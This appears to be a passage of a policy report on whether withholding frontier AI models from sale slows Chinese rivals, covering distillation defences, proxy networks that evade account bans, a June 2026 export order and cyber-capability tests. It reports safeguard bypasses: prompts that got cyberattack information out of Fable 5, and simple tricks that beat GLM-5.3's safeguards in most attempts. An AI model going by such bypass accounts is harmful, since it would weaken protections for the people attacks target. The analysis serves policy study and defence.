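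The dispute matters for withholding because a rival that loses access to American models might do more research of its own. Xu suggests that letting some distillation continue could even help keep China behind, since in his view a student model never surpasses its teacher. R1-Zero is weak evidence that a developer can do without a teacher, but it came before any serious attempt to cut off access. Even if restrictions do stimulate research, the extra ideas would have to be tested on the same limited supply of chips, so the added effort would probably recover only part of the lost time.

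## Choosing a restriction: what each kind blocks and what it costs the lead

Restrictions on American models act mainly on distillation. None of them changes how many chips a Chinese developer has or stops its researchers from reading papers. They differ in how much distillation they prevent and in how much the company that applies them loses.

| Restriction | Effect on distillation | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on independent research | Main cost |
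|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the reasoning | Less useful, mostly in mathematics | None | Hides some clues | Customers can't check the working |
| Blocking countries, with identity checks | More expensive | None | None | Checks on every customer |
| Altering answers for suspected copiers | Less useful, unless the copier notices | None | None | Worse answers for honest customers under suspicion |
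| Vetted customers only | Nearly stops for that model | Slightly harder | None | Most of the model's sales |
| Internal use only | Stops for that model | Harder if the model sits on an isolated network | None, unless the developer also keeps the model secret | All of the model's sales |
| Export licence | Depends on who gets a licence | None | May slow the leader's own foreign staff | Foreign sales |

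### Hiding the reasoning

Google initially showed customers the reasoning traces of its Gemini models but quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation, Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects. Hiding the traces takes little effort, and because it applies to everyone, the provider doesn't have to work out which customers are copying. It hurts academics and customers who want to see how a model reached its answer. Lambert notes that some prominent early research on reasoning was built on Gemini's traces.

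*DistillGuard* provides the strongest evidence that hiding a model's reasoning hinders distillation. In its experiment, removing the reasoning cut the student model's mathematics score by more than half. But it did not harm the student's programming, one of the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted most from Claude.

Copiers also try to recover the reasoning that providers hide. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to extract it. Using Lambert's rate of tokens per prompt, CNAS converts that to between 1 and 2.5 billion tokens, which would be a quarter to three-fifths as large as R1's fine-tuning set. But a rival may not need the hidden reasoning at all. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and DeepSeek still matched the model in school mathematics about four months later.

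### Blocking countries and checking identities

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so every exchange it attributes to a Chinese developer is evidence that such blocks can be evaded. CNAS describes several ways around them. Cloud companies also sell American models, and Amazon promises its customers that it won't share their questions and answers with the developers, so a developer may be unable to see copying of its model there. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass questions on under their own credentials and can spread them over several providers, so no provider sees all of a copier's questions. Copiers can also run similar routing software on their own machines, which leaves no intermediary for investigators to question.

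Grey-market proxies called transfer stations sell access, often through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. The leading reseller of Claude access has made over 50,000 sales. One relay company, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense.

Before losing an account, a copier got an average of about 670 exchanges from it in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, and about 1,150 in the Alibaba campaign it reported in June. At the February rate, and with 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a copier would need about 260 to 640 accounts to collect as much text as R1's fine-tuning set. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic closed accounts twice as fast, the copier would need twice as many. That would cost more but wouldn't end the copying. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation through access spread across so many accounts is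 almost impossible, and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

Companies could catch more copiers by sharing what each of them sees. A transfer station can hide who sent a prompt but not the prompt itself, because the model has to process it. CNAS therefore proposes that developers and cloud companies exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, as internet companies already do with terrorist material. The companies are reluctant because this might violate competition law or a statute that limits what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that such exchanges are lawful.

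NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions used far more than expected for their price. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

Stricter checks affect every customer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it admits that this hurts it with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), analyzing the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, includes the policy among several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed that summer. A nationality check would be even more intrusive, and it wouldn't catch a copier who uses a stolen identity or pays an American to open the account.

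### Altering the answers

The three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A copier who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for bad training data, whereas one whose account is closed knows to open another.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that the answer stays correct but teaches a student less. Instructing a language model to do the rewriting worked well and did not make the teacher's answers less accurate. *DistillGuard* tested cruder defences and found them weak. Paraphrasing the answers barely affected the student, and planting errors mostly damaged its conversation, leaving its mathematics and programming intact. But that student gained nothing in mathematics even from unaltered answers,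 so a defence had little benefit to remove. The defences might have hurt a weaker student more.

Real copiers also look for tampering. The agencies say that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. DeepSeek discarded wrong answers to reasoning problems before training on the rest, which would remove most planted errors in mathematics. Altered answers should do more harm to copiers on long programming tasks, which are hard to check, but they would also do more harm there to honest customers who receive them by mistake.

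If copiers are rare, a detector could flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. Copiers send far more requests than most people, so they are easier to find than this example implies, but a provider would still have to be confident that an account belonged to a copier before spoiling its answers.

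The clearest practical success was a side effect of Fable's protections against misuse, which, according to Anthropic, led Z.AI to copy another American company's model instead of Fable.

### Selling to a few customers, or to none

A developer that limits a model to a small group of vetted customers knows who holds each account, and a burst of millions of questions would stand out. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos. Outsiders can still reach such a model through a partner, and the reported Chinese access to Mythos, if it happened, was an example. Vetting also gives whoever chooses the customers power over other companies. The US government's choice of "trusted" organisations for advanced models in June 2026 drew complaints that it was unfair and opaque, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

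Internal use gives the most protection against distillation, since there are no outside accounts, but it gives up all the income from the model. Lambert describes a middle option, in which a developer closes its API and offers the model only inside its own products, though he doesn't expect any leading company to do this soon. This wouldn't fully keep Chinese developers out either. They already share ordinary subscriptions, and the American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work.

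### How copiers get round a restriction on one model

In its February campaign, MiniMax took only a day to start copying a new Claude model. A copier that switches this fast can start almost as soon as a withheld model goes on sale, so a temporary restriction delays copying by little more than the length of the restriction.

While the model is unavailable, the copier can use the next best one, so its loss depends on the gap between the two. Epoch AI's scores for mid-July 2026 give a rough idea, with American records rising by 14 points a year.

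| Models that Chinese developers can't reach | Best remaining teacher | Loss in points | Equivalent in months of American progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Every American model | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The first two rows are upper limits, because the table includes only record-holders and other American models may score in between. The months measure how much weaker the best teacher becomes, but the rival's delay should be shorter, since the rival also learns from its own reinforcement learning and other data. One company acting alone achieves very little when a competitor sells a model of nearly equal ability, so several companies have to withhold their models together to deprive copiers of more than a few weeks' progress.

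In the last row, the restriction affects some Chinese developers more than others. Moonshot can't learn much from K3, its own model, but Alibaba and Z.AI can download it and learn from it directly. A total block would therefore hold back the leading Chinese developer most, while the others could still catch up with it.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Pakistan Today's *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (2026).

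Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models, found prompts that made Fable give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told officials on several calls that the technique was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

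The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

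Officials and the press gave different reasons:

- **The letter.** Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.
- **The White House adviser David Sacks.** Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, also blamed the company's response.
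- **Semafor's source.** Albergotti reported the suspicion, described earlier, that a group linked to China had already had access to Mythos.

None of these officials cited distillation as the reason. The order therefore can't show how well Washington could design a restriction to slow copying.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that recalling models for such findings would halt new releases across the industry. In later tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable had written an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is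 right, the order kept nothing from China in this instance, because Kimi is a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used those powers in this way. Specialists said that customers use AI models remotely, which export rules don't usually treat as an export. Ten days earlier, CNAS had noted that this gap might leave American providers free to answer a Chinese company's questions even if the department put the company on its trade blacklist. CNAS proposed using the president's emergency economic powers to ban services to named copiers and the middlemen who help them. That ban would be much narrower than a rule against all foreigners and would leave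 other foreign customers and staff alone, but a copier using a false account could evade it just as easily.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, according to The Express Tribune, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

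In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them use a significant amount of its compute for testing and research. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier wrongly stops more ordinary programming requests than before, and sends the requests it stops to Opus 4.8.

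### Whether the order delayed anyone

Nobody has shown that the order slowed a Chinese developer. The 19 days without Fable could have delayed one by at most about 0.6 months. Any delay was probably shorter, because GPT-5.5 Pro was still available and scored almost as high. Measurements of the lag couldn't detect a delay of only days.

The order may have had a longer-lasting effect through the promises that ended it. An administration official said that any future model beyond the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. An executive order Donald Trump signed in June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer such models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme could delay each release by up to a month for the developer's paying customers, and for copiers too if they could not reach the model during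 those weeks.

### What withholding does to the developer's income

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter that included the order, or about $127 million a day. If Fable would have earned a tenth of that, 19 days without it cost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have switched to Opus. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) points out that Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order did not cover.

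Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The order is not an obvious cause, because Fable was on sale for the whole third quarter. Price cuts and discounts took away about $600 million. Mowshowitz adds that people disliked several Claude models and that OpenAI offered a strong competitor.

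AI companies raise much of their money for chips from investors, so investors' reaction to the order could have mattered more than lost sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its forecasts from before the order with those it made six days after. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The order mainly worsened the forecasts for bad outcomes. The low end of the forecast for Anthropic's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the order, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic set its share price on 18 November, earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast from June.

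A long restriction would be more expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it needs sales to grow enormously. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to survive a few months of lost sales from one model but not to pay for those commitments.

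The earlier formula for catch-up time can also convert the leader's lost compute into lost time. If chips and better methods together make a developer ten times more effective each year, then a developer with 10% less compute than it would have had reaches each level of ability about half a month later. With 25% less, it is about a month and a half late. A restriction that delays China by one month but deprives American developers of a quarter of their compute would therefore shrink the lead.

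How much a restriction hurts the lead also depends on where the lost customers go. If Anthropic alone withholds a model, most of its American customers will probably move to OpenAI or Google, and their money will still buy American chips. An order aimed at foreigners sends some of that money abroad. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected that foreign customers might drift away and that developers such as OpenAI might hesitate to release their next models. European politicians had similar concerns. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and the British MP Al Carns noted that hospitals and researchers had been using Fable when it was switched off.

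Philippe and Carns wanted models under their own countries' control, and neither proposed buying Chinese ones. But Chinese open-weight models are an easy choice for anyone who fears being cut off, because no government can switch off weights a customer has already downloaded. No published sales figures show that foreign customers left in large numbers after June. Anthropic told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that stricter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere grow faster (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026).

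### What a withheld model does for its owner's research

A developer can keep using a model it doesn't sell. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, and a warning that the company will lose to competitors if it fails at this. If a private model speeds up research enough, the lead could grow even while the developer's income falls.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

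A doubled pace would eventually matter more than any of the delays above. If the leader doubled its pace today and a rival six months behind kept to the old pace, the lag would stay at six months for the first half-year, because the rival would still be repeating progress the leader made at the old pace. The lag would then grow by half a month every month, reaching nine months a year after the doubling. It would grow more slowly if the rival sped up by distilling the leader's newer models.

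METR's estimate doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from withheld models, because it measured Anthropic's overall progress, and the company's researchers also use the models it sells. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Outsiders can't check most of the most informative evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has been more cautious about its present models. When it said on 10 November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

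The owner would also get this help with its research if it sold the model. Withholding the model keeps rivals from using it as a research tool, which Anthropic says Chinese developers do with the American models they can reach. It also frees the chips that would otherwise serve customers. Those chips are valuable. Anthropic had to buy extra compute at short notice in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and this contributed to an operating loss. But those customers also help pay for the next data centre, so the gain in chips shrinks as the lost income adds up.

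An order like the one in June also gives up part of the research benefit. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best model, and American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. A licence rule that exempted staff would avoid this, but it would not stop an employee from passing on what the model can do.

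## A worked estimate: Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this was largely because of the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link them together.

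Anthropic instead offered the model to partners through Project Glasswing, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. ChinaTalk reports that the first partners included Amazon's cloud division, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million they received. The programme later grew to about 160 organisations.

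The stated aim was to give defenders a head start, not to lengthen the lead over China. The case is still a test of withholding, because the decision kept Chinese developers out along with everyone else. Some Chinese observers expected this to hurt those developers. Founder Park, an outlet for start-up founders, argued that once leading models stop being public, trailing developers can't distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. Analysts at the consultancy IDC thought the gap in finding zero-days might widen and would be hard to close quickly.

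### OpenAI's answer came within weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It scored 161.7 on the Epoch index, and scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161. Judged by general ability, a public American model had therefore equalled the withheld one by then.

The answer is less simple for hacking, because outsiders tested two versions of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. Smith's *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack* gives the institute's figures as 73% on expert-level tasks and three complete attacks in ten attempts on the 32-step simulated company network. GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% on expert tasks and completed the network attack twice in ten attempts, according to *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's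 GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That report places GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview on the expert tasks despite the lower percentage, so the two percentages may come from different sets of tasks. Either way, the results were too close to show which model was better.

In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed the network attack six times in ten. The model also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, three times in ten. GPT-5.5 had never completed that one.

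| Model | When the testers reported | Complete network attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1 May 2026 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

With only ten attempts, chance alone would put the newer Mythos Preview at least this far ahead of GPT-5.5 about one time in 12 if the two were equally good. But a broader comparison supports the May result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the partners' version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Epoch AI thinks the models seemed equal at first because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because several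 of the older benchmarks were nearly solved and no longer showed differences between strong models.

Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in building exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a known flaw into an attack. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws. Glasswing partners discovered more than 10,000 flaws, and 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But the partners were also spending far more on the search. On curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

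By late July the advantage in building exploits had probably disappeared too. UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the network attack, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help.

### Kimi K3 under the same tests

Chinese companies claimed to have caught up well before then. On 24 June the security firm 360 announced tools that it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but a company's description of its own product is poor evidence of parity. The evidence for GLM-5.2 was better. Two outside security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios'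 *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). However, older models were already good at those tasks. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

K3 was a more serious candidate because of its high general scores. Within a week of its 16 July launch, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the network attack and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages.

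| Measure | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

The bottom row measures the worst outcome for a victim, because an attacker who can run any code controls the program. K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws. A model with a 7% chance of success on each would fail on all of them only about one time in 20, and the best American models succeeded on about half, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

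K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. An attacker can try repeatedly, and at that rate ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a real one might have staff who notice the first failed attempt.

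### GLM-5.3, the closest Chinese match

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company first gave the model to selected security partners and published the weights about two weeks later, a much shorter restriction than Anthropic's. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

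Z.AI's most striking claim was that its new model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The score is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially solved, so the benchmark can't distinguish between the best models. Beating Fable 5 also doesn't show that the model matches Mythos, because Anthropic built Fable 5 to hand cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and it performs about as well as Opus on them.

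On harder tests, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates only modestly above its predecessor, Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, a larger set, GLM-5.3 produced 130 successful exploits and Mythos 5 produced 247. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but still behind the leaders.

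The gap was smaller in Anthropic's direct comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If both had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The team also used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

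Anthropic has a motive to stress the threat, but it can also test its own withheld model freely, which few others can, and reporting that a Chinese competitor caught up within months doesn't flatter the company. GLM-5.3 appears to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits on one direct test and probably trailed it on others. For general ability, no Chinese model had reached Mythos Preview's estimated score by mid-August, when K3 still led the Chinese models with 157.3.

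If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, the lag was 4.2 months from Anthropic's announcement to Z.AI's, or 4.7 months to the public release of the weights. Both figures are near the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI found for open models in cyber skills. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.AI's cofounder Tang Jie said in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, so the match would also have come ahead of his deadline.

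Defenders got most of those months as a head start, regardless of how withholding affected Z.AI's schedule. Its end did not bring an immediate disaster. Blanco, citing Nathan Lambert, writes that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

Anthropic says Z.AI switched from Fable to another American company's model. If so, Anthropic's restraint did not deprive Z.AI of a strong teacher model. A company that withholds a model on its own protects that model, but how long this delays a rival also depends on what the company's competitors sell.

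### Why K3 did so much worse at hacking

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would collect few good examples of hacking. The size of the loss is plausible because, on Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Even a copier who got past Opus's filters would be learning from a model much weaker at hacking.

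The Decoder treats the test results as support for the explanation, because the American models showed their full skill only with safeguards off. This shows that the skill was hard to reach, but not that K3 would have acquired it from better answers. The explanation also assumes that Moonshot relied heavily on copying, which Anthropic's request counts suggest but can't prove.

Another possibility is that Moonshot had other priorities. None of the 35 benchmarks it published for K3 tested cyber skills. Z.AI did aim for those skills, and trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. Both models use the same base model, so the improvement came from post-training,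 and it took two months. A Chinese developer that wanted this skill could evidently get much of it quickly.

The testers may also have failed to bring out K3's full ability. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. Their results were preliminary, and UK AISI has said that its methods probably understate open models slightly. But a slight understatement can't explain the gap between 17 steps and 28.5, or between zero successes and 20. K3's own safeguards didn't lower its scores either, since the testers found that it attempted everything they asked.

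Moonshot's priorities probably explain most of the gap. Filtering may also have contributed, which would fit the GLM-5.3 case, where Z.AI combined practice with cyber answers from a less guarded American model. Only Moonshot could separate the two effects, by showing what it trained K3 on. The K3 case shows that using a single date for "catching up" can make estimates of delay misleading, because a rival can be about five months behind in general ability and much further behind in the skill that led the developer to withhold the model.

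### The delay formula with invented numbers

The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose a rival could match the model by month 5 if it were released, by copying it, and by month 9 if it were withheld, through its own work. Withholding the model would then delay the rival by four months.

Now add a 25% chance that a spy steals the weights in month 3, whether or not the developer releases the model:

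**average arrival if released = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 months**

**average arrival if withheld = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 months**

The delay falls to three months. Theft removes a quarter of it, because in a quarter of cases the rival has the model in month 3 anyway.

Suppose also that another American company releases an equal model in month 2. Copying that model takes the same five months, so the rival arrives in month 7, ahead of its own research:

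**average arrival if withheld = 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.0 months**

The delay is now 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 months. The second company's release has halved it, although the first company is still withholding its model.

All three results come from one expression:

**delay = (1 − q) × min(s, r − c)**

Here q is the chance of an early theft, s is the month in which another company releases an equal model, r is the month in which the rival would build its own equal model without access to either, and c is the number of months it needs to copy a model once it has access to one. If the other company's model appears early enough for the rival to copy it before finishing its own, withholding delays the rival by s months. Otherwise, the rival finishes its own model first, and the delay is r − c months. The expression assumes that copying is faster than the rival's own work and that theft would be faster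 than both.

When s is the smaller term, the copying time does not affect the estimate. In the example, before the allowance for theft, the rival loses two months whether copying takes three months or seven.

### The formula with the Mythos figures

General ability and exploit-building need separate estimates because other models matched Mythos Preview in each at different times. Both estimates start from 7 April, when Anthropic could have released the model as usual. Staff had an early version from 24 February, but Anthropic would have needed some weeks for testing whether or not it released the model.

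| Input | Illustrative | General ability | Building exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, equal model on public sale | Month 2 | Month 0.5 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Month 3.5 (late July) |
| r, rival's arrival without it | Month 9 | Month 11 (scaling01's forecast) | Month 4.2 (GLM-5.3) |
| c, copying time | 5 months | 6 months (the recent lag) | 2 months |
| q, chance of early theft | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| **Delay** | **1.5 months** | **About 0.5 months** | **About 2 months** |
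| Range | | 0 to 2 months | 1 to 3.5 months |

The chance of theft is a guess, since a theft might go undiscovered for years. The range for each column allows for a chance anywhere from zero to 25%.

For general ability, the estimated delay is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 months, or about two weeks. It could be zero if Chinese developers gain nothing from having the newest teacher model instead of the previous one. It could reach two months if GPT-5.5 Pro did not match Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself withheld that level of general ability for only two months, because on 9 June it released Fable 5, which scored higher than the estimate for Mythos Preview.

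For building exploits, the rival's fastest route without Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, which arrived in month 4.2, before anyone could have finished copying a public equal from late July. Copying takes roughly two months, judging by the time between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model. The estimated delay is therefore 0.9 × (4.2 − 2), or about two months. With three months for copying and a 25% chance of theft, it falls to 0.9 months. With one month for copying, no theft, and the rival's arrival counted from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the late-July equals limit the delay to 3.5 months.

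This second estimate assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview without effective cyber filters, which would have let copiers collect its attack methods. If Anthropic had released the model with filters as good as Fable's, copiers would have got Opus-level answers to cyber questions, and the extra delay from withholding would have been close to zero. Withholding would then mainly have given Anthropic time to build the filters, which it had ready by June.

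The estimate depends just as much on counting GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos Preview. Requiring a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench as well would put the match later than August and make the estimated delay longer. But copying would also take longer to meet that stricter standard, so the delay would grow by less than the match date moved.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the illustrative example, and leaving the others alone, shows how unequal their effects are.

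| Input | Starting value | Lower value and delay | Higher value and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of an equal American release | 2 | 0.5 gives 0.4 months | 4 gives 3.0 months |
| Chance of early theft | 25% | 0% gives 2.0 months | 50% gives 1.0 month |
| Copying time | 5 months | 3 gives 1.5 months | 7 gives 1.5 months |
| Rival's own arrival | Month 9 | 7 gives 1.5 months | 14 gives 1.5 months |

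The estimate depends most on when another company releases an equally capable model. Over a wide range, the rival's own development speed has no effect, because the rival catches up sooner by copying that model. This makes a restriction easier to judge, since release dates are public, while nobody outside China knows how fast a Chinese developer would go alone.

The same pattern holds for the Mythos figures on general ability. If OpenAI had also held back GPT-5.5 Pro until Fable 5 appeared in June, the delay would have been about 1.9 months instead of half a month. If every American developer had withheld every equally capable model until the rival caught up by itself, the same inputs give a delay of 0.9 × (11 − 6), or 4.5 months. That would have meant keeping Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and their successors off the market for most of a year.

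The estimated delay for building exploits depends most on the date of GLM-5.3 and the copying time, because the delay is the difference between them. An error of a month in either one changes the estimate by about 0.9 months, whereas raising the chance of theft from 10% to 25% shortens it by only 0.3 months. The copying time is less reliable, since it comes from one developer's release schedule, and Z.AI was already using answers from American models when it kept to that schedule.
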